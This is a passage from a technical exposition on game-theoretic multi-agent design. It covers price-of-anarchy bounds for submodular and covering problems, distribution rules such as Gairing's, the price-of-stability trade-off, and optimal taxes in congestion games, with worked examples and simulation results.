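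If the welfare is monotone and submodular, every equilibrium of a common-goal game reaches at least half of the optimum. Let $S$ be the collection of all agents' choices at equilibrium, $s_i$ agent $i$'s choice, $S_{-i}$ the choices of everyone else, and $O$ the optimal collection with choices $o_i$. $V$ gives the welfare of any collection and is never negative. Adding all the optimal choices to the equilibrium, one agent after another, gives

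$$V(O) \le V(S \cup O) \le V(S) + \sum_i \left[V(S_{-i} \cup o_i) - V(S_{-i})\right].$$

The left inequality holds because $V$ is monotone. The right one holds because $o_i$ adds at least as much to the smaller collection $S_{-i}$ as it did when it came after all of $S$ and the earlier optimal choices. At equilibrium, agent $i$ can't do better with $o_i$ than with $s_i$, so

$$V(O) \le V(S) + \sum_i \left[V(S) - V(S_{-i})\right] \le 2V(S).$$

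The last step uses diminishing returns again. Each agent adds no more by arriving last than it would if the agents arrived in order, and the in-order additions sum to at most $V(S)$.

Adrian Vetta proved this bound in 2002 for a wider class called valid utility games. Agents in these games may have different payoffs, as long as each receives at least what it adds to the welfare and the payoffs sum to no more than the total welfare. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) showed that the guarantee in these games stays at exactly one half for any mixture of selfish and altruistic agents. The two-agent covering example, which stops at 1 out of 2, shows that no higher guarantee is possible.

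Some kinds of submodular welfare have better guarantees. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, derived an exact formula for problems in which the value of a resource depends on how many agents choose it. One of their applications assigns vehicles to targets. Each vehicle acquires its target with probability $p$, so a second vehicle is useful if the first one fails. If every vehicle maximises the expected value of the acquired targets, the formula gives a price of anarchy of $1/(1+p)$. The guarantee is one half for $p = 1$, which is a covering problem, two thirds for $p = 0.5$ and 91 percent for $p = 0.1$, since vehicles that usually fail rarely duplicate one another's work. Agents can also do better than one half on covering problems if they maximise something other than the system welfare.

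Agents can get at least half of the optimum without reaching an equilibrium. In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher analysed greedy algorithms, which build a solution one choice at a time and always take the choice that adds most. Agents follow the same rule if they choose once each, in a fixed order, and each picks the action that adds most to the choices before it. The equilibrium proof still works with the choices of the agents before $i$ in place of $S_{-i}$, so the result is again at least half of the optimum. Agents can take a very long time to reach an equilibrium, while one pass takes only as many steps as there are agents. Any improving moves after that pass can only raise the result.

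### Which equilibrium the agents reach

The price of anarchy covers every equilibrium, including ones the agents would rarely reach. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 4, suppose one agent starts on A and the other on B. Whichever agent moves first joins the other, so both end up on A if the agent on B moves first, and on B otherwise. If the order is random, the average payoff is 7, compared with a worst case of 4. The result depends on the starting point and the order of moves as well as the payoffs.

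A designer who chooses the agents' rule can favour the best equilibrium by letting them make occasional mistakes. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent revises its action in each round while the others keep theirs. It picks action $a_i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U_i(a_i, a_{-i})}$. The choice is uniformly random when $\beta$ is 0, and the agent chooses its best response more reliably as $\beta$ grows.

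With a common goal $W$, the share of time that the agents spend at each joint action $a$ approaches

$$\mu(a) = \frac{e^{\beta W(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta W(a')}}.$$

In this formula, the weight on a joint action depends only on its welfare, not on whether it is an equilibrium or where the agents started. For large $\beta$, nearly all the weight falls on the optimum. In *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024) note that many other rules, such as repeated best responses, also reach an equilibrium, but that only log-linear learning and its variants are known to reach the best one.

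Reliability takes time. If both agents are on B in the game with payoffs of 10 and 4, one of them has to make a mistake that loses 4 before they can reach A.

| $\beta$ | Long-run share of time with both on A | Average rounds to get from both on B to both on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 18 |
| 1 | 99.7% | 112 |
| 2 | 99.9994% | about 5,960 |

Maddux and colleagues proved the first bound on this time for all potential games, a class that includes every common-goal game. The number of rounds needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best potential on average grows polynomially in $1/\epsilon$ but exponentially in the number of agents. They argue that the exponential growth is unavoidable in general, because the agents are solving an NP-complete problem. If the agents are interchangeable, the bound is also polynomial in their number. They proved similar bounds for agents that compare only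 two actions per round, and for agents that observe noisy payoffs.

The bound is too loose to predict how long real agents would take. For ten agents with four actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it can exceed $10^{600}$ rounds, although a central computer could check all of the roughly one million joint actions. The rule may be much faster in practice, as it is in the two-agent game. But agents that follow it must accept some bad moves, so a system that must perform well from the start may do better with a single greedy pass and its guarantee of one half.

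## Designing what each agent maximises

When the agents are machines, a designer can choose what each of them maximises. Utility design is the task of choosing these objectives well. If every agent maximises the system welfare on a covering problem, the guarantee is only half of the optimal welfare. Other objectives guarantee more system welfare.

In the standard model, each resource $r$ has a value $v_r$. An agent that chooses it earns $v_r f(j)$, where $j$ is the number of agents on the resource, including itself. An agent that chooses several resources adds up its earnings:

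$$U_i(a) = \sum_{r \in a_i} v_r\, f(|a|_r),$$

where $|a|_r$ is the number of agents on $r$ under the joint action $a$. The designer picks the function $f$, the distribution rule, before knowing the agents, their options or the values. Multiplying $f$ by a positive constant changes nobody's choices, so by convention $f(1) = 1$.

The earnings are only numbers in an agent's program, so unlike shares of real money, they don't have to add up to the system welfare. An agent can compute its earnings using only the values of the resources open to it and the number of agents on each. Every game of this kind is a congestion game, so if agents move one at a time, each to increase its own earnings, they always reach an equilibrium.

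### Three distribution rules

Under marginal contribution, an agent receives the welfare the system would lose if that agent left. In a covering problem, an agent alone on a resource receives the resource's full value, and agents that share a resource receive nothing. Each agent ranks its options exactly as if it were maximising system welfare, but the price of anarchy is still one half. Under equal share, the agents on a resource split its value equally.

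Martin Gairing found a third rule in 2009, which lies between these two. If at most $k$ agents can choose the same resource, it is

$$f(j) = (j-1)!\,\frac{S_j}{S_1}, \qquad \text{where} \quad S_j = \frac{1}{j!} + \frac{1}{(j+1)!} + \dots + \frac{1}{(k-1)!} + \frac{1}{(k-1)\,(k-1)!}.$$

For $j = k$, only the last term of $S_j$ remains. The table lists the rule's values for $k = 10$, from Ramaswamy and colleagues. These values barely change for larger $k$.

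| Agents on the resource | Marginal contribution | Equal share | Gairing's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.180 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.113 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.065 |
| Price of anarchy with any number of agents | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.632 |

In the two-agent covering example from the first section, A could choose r1 or r2, worth 1 each, and B could choose r1 or the worthless r3. With a common goal, the agents were stuck at a total value of 1, with A on r1 and B on r3. Under Gairing's rule, B earns 0 on r3 and would earn 0.418 on r1, so it moves to r1. A then earns only 0.418 on r1, so it moves to r2, where it earns 1, and the total value reaches the optimum of 2.

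B's move does not itself increase the covered value. In the version with r2 worth 0.99 and r3 worth 0.01, it lowers the covered value from 1.01 to 1, before A's move raises it to 1.99. An agent that maximised system welfare would never make that move.

Equal share also solves this example, but it can draw too many agents to the same resource. Suppose ten agents can all choose a resource worth 1, and each also has a private one worth 0.099. Under equal share, each earns 0.1 when all ten choose the shared resource, so none leaves and the system gets 1 out of a possible 1.89. Under Gairing's rule, six agents stay, because each earns 0.113 and a seventh would earn only 0.095, and the system gets about 1.40. Marginal contribution does best here, because an agent earns nothing from a resource that another agent is also using, so the agents spread out to the optimum.

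### The price of anarchy as a linear programme

Comparing distribution rules requires the price of anarchy of each, which is a worst case over infinitely many problems. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden expressed its calculation as a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

The analysis first restricts each agent to two actions, the one it plays at the worst equilibrium and the one it plays in the optimum, which doesn't change the ratio between the two outcomes. A resource then matters only through its value and three counts: $s$ agents use it only at the equilibrium, $t$ only in the optimum, and $x$ in both. Let $\theta(s,x,t)$ be the total value of all resources with these counts, and let $w(j)$ be the welfare from a resource of value 1 with $j$ agents on it. In covering problems, $w(j) = 1$ for every $j \geq 1$.

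No agent gains by switching alone to its part in the optimum. Adding up this condition over all agents gives

$$\sum_{s,x,t} \left[s\, f(s+x) - t\, f(s+x+1)\right] \theta(s,x,t) \ge 0.$$

The programme fixes the welfare at equilibrium, $\sum w(s+x)\,\theta(s,x,t)$, at 1 and maximises the optimal welfare, $\sum w(t+x)\,\theta(s,x,t)$, over non-negative $\theta$. If the maximum is $W^*$, the price of anarchy is $1/W^*$.

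The sum of the agents' conditions could hold even if one agent would gain by switching, which would make the result too pessimistic. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden ruled this out by building a real problem from any solution of the programme. They split the resources into equal copies and arranged them in a ring so that all agents are in the same position. If the sum is not negative, no agent can therefore gain by switching.

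With two agents, one can solve the programme for covering problems by hand. There are two ways to do badly:

- Each agent is alone on a resource worth 1/2, and its part in the optimum is the other agent's resource plus an empty one. Switching alone would earn it $f(2)/2$ plus the value of the empty resource, so it stays put as long as that value is at most $(1 - f(2))/2$. The optimum can then be as high as $2 - f(2)$.
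- Both agents are on a resource worth 1, and an empty resource is worth at most $f(2)$. The optimum can then be as high as $1 + f(2)$.

Under marginal contribution, $f(2)$ is 0, and the first case gives a price of anarchy of 1/2. Raising $f(2)$ makes agents more willing to double up, which improves the first case and worsens the second. At $f(2) = 1/2$, both cases give a price of anarchy of 2/3, the best guarantee for two agents.

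For more agents, a second linear programme finds the best $f$. Every linear programme has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. For $n$ agents, the dual has two unknowns and $2n^2 + 1$ constraints. One of the unknowns appears only as a multiplier of $f$, and multiplying $f$ by a positive constant has no effect. The designer can therefore drop that unknown and treat $f(1), \dots, f(n)$ as unknowns. For ten agents, the resulting programme has 11 unknowns and 201 constraints. *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) applies the same method to agents that minimise costs.

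The smoothness argument, which gave the bounds for selfish routing, is too weak here. For welfare problems, it requires that the agents' earnings add up to no more than the system welfare. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden proved that, under this condition, its bound is highest for equal share, and that this highest bound is one half for covering problems. Cutting everyone's earnings by a tenth weakens the bound, even though it changes no agent's choice.

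### Why covering problems stop at 1 − 1/e

The two-agent calculation extends to any number of agents. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that if $f$ never rises and at most $k$ agents can choose the same resource, the price of anarchy is $1/(1+\chi)$. Here $\chi$ is the largest of the numbers $j f(j) - f(j+1)$, for $j$ from 1 to $k-1$, and $(k-1) f(k)$. A designer therefore wants $\chi$ to be small, which requires

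$$f(j+1) \ge j f(j) - \chi.$$

Starting from $f(1) = 1$, this gives $f(2) \ge 1 - \chi$, then $f(3) \ge 2 - 3\chi$, and in general

$$f(j) \ge (j-1)! \left(1 - \chi \sum_{i=1}^{j-1} \frac{1}{i!}\right).$$

The sum approaches $e - 1$, about 1.718. If $\chi$ is below $1/(e-1)$, the bracket stays above a fixed positive number while the factorial in front of it grows without limit. The earnings from a crowded resource would then also have to grow without limit, which contradicts the requirement that $(k-1) f(k)$ is at most $\chi$. With no limit on the number of agents, the smallest possible $\chi$ is therefore $1/(e-1)$, about 0.582, and the best price of anarchy is $1 - 1/e$, about 0.632. Gairing's rule achieves this by making all the quantities that determine $\chi$ equal.

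Allowing a wider range of rules doesn't raise the guarantee. Paccagnan and Marden found the same optimum when they allowed $f$ to increase, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that giving different agents different rules doesn't help either.

This is also the limit for fast central algorithms mentioned in the first section, so agents that see only their own resources get the same worst-case guarantee as a fast central planner once they reach an equilibrium. They are known to reach one quickly in simple cases, for example when each agent picks a fixed number of resources from its own list.

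The guarantee is slightly higher if the designer knows that few agents can meet on a resource. It is 0.667 if at most two can, 0.636 for three and 0.633 for four. In Paccagnan and Marden (2017), *The Importance of System-Level Information in Multiagent Systems Design*, the designer knows only an upper limit on how many can meet. Suppose the limit is ten, but the designer expects two. Gairing's rule for ten guarantees 0.632 in any case. A rule that is optimal for two, with the remaining values chosen as well as possible, guarantees 0.667 if the designer is right but only 0.590 if three or more agents can meet, so the possible loss is slightly larger than the possible gain.

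The designer can avoid this bet by letting the agents learn the number. The same work describes an algorithm in which agents update the rule while they adjust their choices. Its worst-case guarantee is at least as good as that of the best rule for the true number. On individual problems, either approach can perform better.

Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions*, extended the result from covering problems to any resource whose welfare rises by less with each additional agent. The guarantee depends on the curvature $c$, which is 0 if the last agent adds as much as the first and 1 if it adds nothing. They constructed a rule with a price of anarchy of $1 - c/e$, which is 0.632 for $c = 1$ and about 0.82 for $c = 0.5$. No fast central algorithm can guarantee more for this class of problems, unless P = NP.

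Their construction starts with simple welfare curves that rise in a straight line up to some number of agents, then rise more slowly or stay flat, and they found the best $f$ for each. Any other curve in the class is a weighted sum of the simple ones, and the same weighted sum of the corresponding $f$s gives an $f$ with the required guarantee. A designer who knows nothing about the curvature can use the version for $c = 1$.

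### Anarchy against stability

Gairing's rule improves the worst equilibrium, but it can make the best one worse. Suppose agent A can only take resource r1, worth 1, and agent B can take r1 or r2, worth 0.4. The best total is 1.4, reached when B takes r2. Under Gairing's rule, B earns 0.418 by joining A on r1 and 0.4 by taking r2, so it joins A, and the only equilibrium has a total of 1. Under marginal contribution, B would earn nothing on r1, so it would take r2 and the agents would reach the optimum.

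Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that no distribution rule avoids this conflict. They first showed that the price of stability of a non-increasing rule is the smallest of the numbers

$$\frac{1}{1 + (j-1) f(j)}$$

for $j$ from 1 to $k$. It equals 1 only if $f(j) = 0$ for every $j$ above 1, and this is marginal contribution, whose price of anarchy is one half. A price of anarchy above one half requires $\chi$ to be below 1. Since $1 - f(2)$ is at most $\chi$, this means that $f(2)$ must be positive. There is then always a problem like the one with A and B, in which the second resource is worth slightly less than $f(2)$ and B crowds in with A.

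The exact trade-off for an unlimited number of agents follows from their formula:

| Guaranteed price of anarchy | Best possible price of stability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.846 |
| 0.60 | 0.750 |
| 0.62 | 0.721 |
| 0.63 | 0.677 |
| 0.632 ($1 - 1/e$) | 0.632 |

At the end of the scale, the guarantee for the best equilibrium is no higher than the one for the worst. For example, if ten agents can all choose a resource worth 1, and each also has a private resource worth slightly less than 0.065, then under Gairing's rule all ten choose the shared resource. Their total value is 1, while the best possible is about 1.58.

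The better end of the scale depends on how the agents reach an equilibrium. If they make improving moves and stop at the first equilibrium they reach, the price of anarchy is the relevant guarantee, and Gairing's rule is the safer choice. Log-linear learning, in which agents occasionally make mistakes, eventually favours the best equilibrium, so marginal contribution would be better for agents with enough time to run it.

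### Information that removes the trade-off

Agents can avoid the trade-off if they know slightly more than the state of their own resources. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' scheme, each agent compares two numbers. The first is the value of the best resource among its own options that no other agent covers. The second is the value of the best uncovered resource that it could help to cover, directly or through a chain of moves. In a chain, the agent takes over another agent's resource, that agent takes over a third agent's, and so on until the last one moves to the uncovered resource. The agent uses marginal contribution if the first number is at least as large as the second, and Gairing's rule otherwise.

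In the example with the resource worth 0.4, suppose B is on r1 with A. B's best uncovered option is worth 0.4, and no chain offers more because A has nowhere else to go. B therefore uses marginal contribution, under which it earns nothing on r1, so it leaves and the system gets 1.4. In the original covering example, B is on the worthless r3, but if it took r1, A could move to r2, which is worth 1. B therefore uses Gairing's rule and moves to r1, and A moves to r2. The agents reach the optimum in both examples, although each rule alone fails in one of them.

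The price of stability is 1 under this scheme. At the optimum, no chain of moves can lead to a better uncovered resource than an agent's own best one, because making those moves would raise welfare above the optimum. All agents therefore use marginal contribution, and none can gain by moving. Ramaswamy and colleagues also proved that the price of anarchy is as high as under Gairing's rule alone.

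They describe the extra information as minimal and easy to obtain, which seems optimistic for large systems, where a chain can run through many agents and someone has to pass on each agent's options. They leave open whether less information would be enough.

### The first rounds

All these guarantees apply only at equilibrium. Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games*, studied what happens before agents reach it. In their model, agents start with no resources and take turns, each choosing its best action given what the others are doing.

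On covering problems, no rule can guarantee more than half of the optimum after one round, and a common goal already guarantees half. The guarantee still can't exceed half after any fixed number of rounds, because there is always some problem in which the agents need longer. The guarantee can rise to 0.632 of the optimum only when the agents reach equilibrium.

Konda and colleagues proved that a rule with the best guarantee at equilibrium can have an arbitrarily low guarantee after one round. Suppose ten agents arrive one after another at a shared resource worth 1. The first has no alternative, and the $j$th has a private resource worth slightly less than $f(j)$. Under Gairing's rule, the $j$th agent earns $f(j)$ by joining the others, so after one round all ten are on the shared resource. Their total value is 1, while the optimum is about 2.42. With more agents, the optimum grows without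 limit, because $f(j)$ shrinks only about as fast as $1/j$ and the sum of such terms is unbounded. In the second round, many of the agents leave for their private resources.

A designer with time for only one round should therefore have each agent maximise the common goal. With more time, the choice depends on how quickly agents settle in typical problems, which can't be inferred from the worst case.

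### Typical problems

Paccagnan and Marden tested the rules on the vehicle-target problem from the previous section. They generated 100,000 random problems, each with ten vehicles, eleven targets and a success probability of $p = 0.8$. Each vehicle could choose between two random targets, and each target had a random value between 0 and 1. The problems were small enough that they could find every equilibrium and the optimum by checking all combinations. The best rule in the table comes from the second linear programme.

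| Distribution rule | Guaranteed share of the optimum | Lowest share in 100,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal share | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Best rule | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The three rules rank in the same order in theory and in the simulation, and even the worst result on a random problem was well above the guarantee. For any threshold up to 95 percent of the optimum, the best rule had a smaller share of problems at or below that threshold than the other two did.

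Paccagnan and Marden's second test was about storing popular films and songs close to mobile phone users. They placed 100 storage nodes and 1,000 items at random on a grid of 800 by 800 cells. Each node could store five items, and only items whose centre of demand was within 200 cells. The most popular items were requested far more often than the rest. They compared equal share with Gairing's rule on 100,000 such problems, measuring the fraction of all requests that the nodes could serve.

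Gairing's rule did better both on average and in the worst case. Each rule's worst result was at least 10 percent better than its theoretical guarantee, which is 0.5 for equal share and 0.632 for Gairing's rule. These results probably understate how close the nodes came to the optimum, which was too hard to compute. The 100 nodes can hold at most 500 of the 1,000 items, so no arrangement could have served every request. The nodes settled quickly, after an average of 5.6 rounds under equal share and 5.4 under Gairing's rule, and never took more than 11. The slow cases behind the results of Konda and colleagues seem to be rare in problems like this one.

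The objective with the best worst case doesn't always have the best typical case. Chandan and colleagues ran 1,000 random vehicle-target problems for each of three values of $p$ between 0.5 and 0.7, and let the vehicles take turns until they settled. They compared their general rule for diminishing returns with equal share and with a common goal. The general rule's worst result was the highest of the three, as intended. The common goal's worst result was the lowest, but its median was the highest. With all three objectives, the vehicles reached the optimum in at least a quarter of the problems.

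This doesn't contradict the earlier simulation, which measured the worst equilibrium of each problem instead of the one the agents reached. Vehicles with a common goal have some bad equilibria but seldom end up in them. Rules like Gairing's therefore protect against rare bad outcomes, and the common goal may be the better choice for a system that solves many ordinary problems. Chandan and colleagues suggest designing rules for the expected result instead of the worst one.

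### When agents cannot see each other

An agent can compute $f(j)$ only if it knows how many others are on the resource. Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025), in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, extended both linear programmes to systems in which each agent sees only some of the others. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, then proved that if even one agent cannot see one other agent, no distribution rule guarantees more than half of the optimum on covering problems, so Gairing's rule loses its advantage.

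A small example shows why. Agent C can choose a resource worth 1 or one worth 0.99, and agent D can only choose the first. If C cannot see D, it behaves as if it were alone and takes the first resource, whatever $f$ is. The system then gets 1 out of a possible 1.99. If C and D could never choose the same resource, C's inability to see D would do no harm, so the limit applies only to designers who must allow for such overlap.

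The guarantee drops further as more agents become unable to see the others. If $\kappa$ of the $n$ agents see nobody but remain visible to the rest, the best possible price of anarchy is the larger of $1/(1+\kappa)$ and $1/n$. With three such agents out of fifteen, it is 1/4, and marginal contribution achieves it. Marginal contribution also achieves 1/2 whenever at least one agent in every pair can see the other. Marginal contribution, the simplest rule, is thus often the best one when some agents cannot see everyone. These results cover only problems that have an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, and with some patterns of visibility there may be no such equilibrium.

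Visibility makes no difference if each additional agent on a resource adds more welfare than the one before. Singh and Brown proved that the best guarantee is then $n/w(n)$, and that agents achieve it if each ignores the others and always earns the full value. If welfare grows with the square of the number of agents, ten agents are guaranteed only a tenth of the optimum.

Between these two extremes, a designer may not need to know which agents will lose sight of the others. Singh and colleagues computed guarantees for fifteen agents, with $j$ agents on a resource producing a welfare of $\sqrt{j}$. The best rule for agents that all see each other still had a guarantee close to the best possible after some or all of them lost sight of the others. When welfare grows as $j^{0.75}$, the guarantee for fifteen agents remains just above one half even if none of them can see any other.

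## Taxes, and a central planner with limited computing time

On covering problems, agents with well-designed objectives match the guarantee of the best polynomial-time central algorithm. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, proved a similar result for congestion games. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total cost below a certain multiple of the optimum, even if it controls every agent. But a polynomial-time algorithm can compute taxes that keep every equilibrium within that multiple. For linear costs the multiple is 2, compared with 2.5 for untaxed selfish agents.

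### The limit for a fast planner

The multiple depends on how steeply costs rise. Suppose that each of the $x$ users of a resource incurs a cost $\ell(x)$, so that the resource adds $x\,\ell(x)$ to the system cost. If $\ell$ never falls and each additional user adds at least as much to $x\,\ell(x)$ as the one before, the factor is

$$\rho_\ell = \sup_{x \in \{1, 2, \dots\}} \frac{\mathbb{E}[P\,\ell(P)]}{x\,\ell(x)},$$

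where $P$ is a random number with a Poisson distribution of mean $x$. This distribution describes counts of many independent, individually unlikely events, such as the calls that reach a switchboard in a minute. The denominator is the cost of a resource with exactly $x$ users. The numerator is its expected cost if the number of users is random and $x$ is only the average.

For $\ell(x) = x$, the numerator is the mean of $P^2$, which is $x^2 + x$. The ratio is $1 + 1/x$, which is largest at $x = 1$, where it equals 2. For $\ell(x) = x^d$, the ratio is also largest at $x = 1$, where it equals the $(d+1)$th Bell number, the number of ways to divide $d+1$ objects into groups. The ratio is 5 for quadratic costs, 15 for cubic costs and 52 for the fourth power. For exponential costs the ratio has no upper limit, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a cost within any finite multiple of the optimum.

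Poorly coordinated agents in a congestion game can spread over resources much as random agents would, even though nothing in the game is random. In a small example, two agents share four resources with $\ell(x) = x$, and each chooses between two plans.

| | Agent 1 uses | Agent 2 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Plan B | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |

If both agents follow the same plan, each resource has one user and the total cost is 4. If they follow different plans, they collide on one resource and leave another empty, and the total cost is 6. In larger versions with $h$ agents, the total cost is $2 - 1/h$ times as high when the agents follow different plans as when they follow the same one. This ratio is 1.5 for two agents and 1.75 for four. It approaches 2 as $h$ grows and the number of users on each resource approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1.

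Matching the plans in one such block is easy. Paccagnan and Gairing's hard problems contain many blocks, and each agent belongs to several of them and makes one choice that fixes its plan in all of them. In some of these problems, the agents can match in every block. In others, whatever the agents choose, all but a small fraction of the blocks contain no two agents that match. Telling the two kinds of problem apart is NP-hard, and the lowest possible cost is almost twice as high in the second kind. A fast algorithm that always came within 1.9 times the optimum could tell them apart, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

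The same limit applies to finding good equilibria. In an untaxed game with linear costs, the total cost of the best equilibrium is at most about 1.58 times the optimum. Since this is below 2, no fast algorithm can find that equilibrium in every game unless P = NP. A planner may therefore be unable to find a good equilibrium to propose to the agents, even when one exists.

### Why the limit is close to 1 on roads

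The factor of 2 arises when congestion accounts for the whole cost of using a resource. Most of a car journey would take time even on an empty road. If $\ell(x) = \alpha x + \beta$, the ratio in the formula is

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha x + \beta},$$

which is again largest at $x = 1$. Paccagnan and Gairing therefore state the factor as $1 + q$, where $q$ is the largest value of $\alpha/(\alpha + \beta)$ among the resources. This is the part of a lone user's cost that comes from the congestion term. A road that takes 10 minutes when empty, and 0.01 minutes longer for each car, has a $q$ of about 0.001, so the factor is 1.001.

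Transport researchers usually assume that delays grow with the fourth power of traffic, which gives a worst-case factor of 52. The fixed part of the travel time lowers this factor too. The factor is about 1.006 if a road's travel time doubles when 1,000 cars use it, and about 1.69 if ten cars are enough to double it. Paccagnan and Gairing found factors close to 1 for standard test networks, including Sioux Falls.

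The factor matters more in systems with a few large agents, such as computing jobs on shared machines. When there are very many drivers and each is a tiny share of the traffic, a planner can compute the optimum quickly and enforce it with tolls.

### How the tax works

The planner first solves a relaxed problem in which agents may divide themselves among their options, for example by sending 70 percent of an agent along one route and 30 percent along another. Let $v_r$ be the resulting number of agents on resource $r$, which need not be a whole number. The planner chooses the division that minimises the sum of

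$$p_r(v_r) = \mathbb{E}[P\,\ell_r(P)], \qquad P \text{ Poisson with mean } v_r.$$

This sum is a convex function, so a fast algorithm can get as close to its minimum as the planner wants.

The planner then sets the taxes so that each of the $x$ actual users of resource $r$ faces a combined cost and tax of $f_r(x)$. It starts from $f_r(1) = p_r(v_r)/v_r$ and continues with

$$v_r\, f_r(x+1) = p_r(v_r) + x\, f_r(x) - x\,\ell_r(x).$$

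For $\ell_r(x) = x$, these equations give $f_r(x) = x + v_r$. The tax is then a flat charge of $v_r$, the number of users in the relaxed plan, regardless of how many agents actually use the resource.

For this case, one can prove the bound of 2 in a few lines. Let $x_r$ be the number of users at a taxed equilibrium. No agent gains by switching to any one of its options, so none would gain on average by picking an option at random in the proportions of the relaxed plan. Adding this condition over all agents gives

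$$\sum_r x_r (x_r + v_r) \le \sum_r v_r (x_r + 1 + v_r).$$

The products $x_r v_r$ appear on both sides and cancel. If $o_r$ is the number of users in the optimum, then

$$\sum_r x_r^2 \le \sum_r (v_r^2 + v_r) \le \sum_r (o_r^2 + o_r) \le 2 \sum_r o_r^2.$$

The middle step holds because the planner could have chosen the optimum as its relaxed plan. The last step holds because $o_r$ is a whole number. The tax removes the product of equilibrium and optimal numbers. A similar product remained in the proof of 5/2 for untaxed agents, and bounding it raised the limit.

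In the four-driver example that reaches 5/2, the drivers spend 10 minutes in total at the bad equilibrium, compared with 4 at the optimum. The relaxed plan puts one driver on each of the four roads that take time, so each of these roads gets a toll worth one minute. Counting tolls as time, the detour through W then takes the driver from U to V 5 minutes, and the direct road would take 4, so this driver switches. With these tolls, the optimum is the only equilibrium.

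Like the smoothness bounds, the guarantee covers low-regret agents whose actions never settle, so a planner can use the taxes in a central algorithm that simulates taxed agents as they learn and keeps the best joint action they try. Paccagnan and Gairing proved that this takes polynomial time and comes as close as desired to the best possible guarantee. In the worst case, a planner with limited computing time who controls every agent can therefore do no better than to simulate selfish agents with the right taxes.

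### Taxes that use only local information

To compute these taxes, the planner has to know every agent's options and every resource's cost function. Paccagnan and colleagues asked how much is lost if the toll on each resource may depend only on that resource's own cost function and its current number of users. The planner can set such a toll without knowing where drivers are going, and it stays valid when drivers change their destinations or new roads open.

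A linear programme similar to the one for distribution rules gives the best local toll. If a cost function is a sum of simple terms, such as $3x + 2x^2$, the best toll is three times the best toll for $x$ plus twice the best toll for $x^2$. A designer can therefore solve one programme for each term and reuse the results for any cost function built from those terms.

The table shows the worst-case cost as a multiple of the optimum. The columns give the highest power of the number of users in the cost functions.

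| Arrangement | Linear | Quadratic | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent minimises the total cost | 3 | 13 | 391 |
| Selfish agents, no tax | 2.5 | 9.58 | 267.64 |
| Best fixed local toll | 2.15 | 5.33 | 89.41 |
| Best local toll that varies with the number of users | 2.012 | 5.101 | 55.45 |
| Best fast-to-compute taxes using the whole instance | 2 | 5 | 52 |
| Best fast central algorithm | 2 | 5 | 52 |
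| Planner with unlimited computing time | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For linear costs, global information improves the guarantee by less than 1 percent. The last three rows show that limited computing time worsens it far more, since most of the gap between 2.012 and 1 remains when a central planner has to work fast.

The best local toll makes agents less reluctant to join others, whereas a common goal makes them more reluctant. Suppose that a resource costs each of its $x$ users $x$. For one, two, three and four users, a selfish agent faces costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an agent that counts its effect on everyone faces 1, 3, 5 and 7. Under the best local toll, the cost including the toll rises in the proportions 1, 1.50, 2.02 and 2.58. In the four-driver example, the global toll of one minute gives costs of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are in almost the same proportions.

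No local toll can guarantee less than 2.012. Paccagnan and colleagues point to games in which each agent chooses one of several identical machines. A local toll treats these machines alike, and the worst equilibrium remains an equilibrium under any such toll.

Minimizing the price of anarchy weakens the guarantee for the best equilibrium, as it did for covering problems. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, proved that the local tax with the lowest price of anarchy has an equally high price of stability. For linear costs, there are therefore games in which even the best equilibrium under that tax costs about 2.012 times the optimum, compared with at most about 1.58 times without any tax. They also showed that, for linear or quadratic costs, some local taxes improve one of the two guarantees without worsening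 the other, so leaving the game untaxed is not a sensible compromise.

### If P equals NP

The match between taxes and central control depends on P differing from NP, which nobody has proved. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they differ at 96 percent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 percent after a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which held that certain NP-hard problems take exponential time, and raised it slightly after the proof of a related conjecture in algebra. If P equals NP and the resulting algorithm is practical, a planner could find the optimum itself. The guarantee for taxed agents would still hold, but it would no longer match what the planner can do.

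In *Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games*, Fischer, Gairing and Paccagnan (2023) studied games with agents of different sizes and "fair" interventions, such as taxes, that treat identical agents identically. They proved a lower bound on the price of anarchy under fair interventions that holds even with unlimited computing time, and they designed taxes that reach this bound and can be computed quickly. For example, when $n$ identical agents choose among $n$ identical links, and each agent's cost is the number of agents on its link, any fair intervention leaves an equilibrium in which all the agents randomise in the same way. At best, each agent picks every link with equal probability, and the expected cost is $2 - 1/n$ times the optimum.

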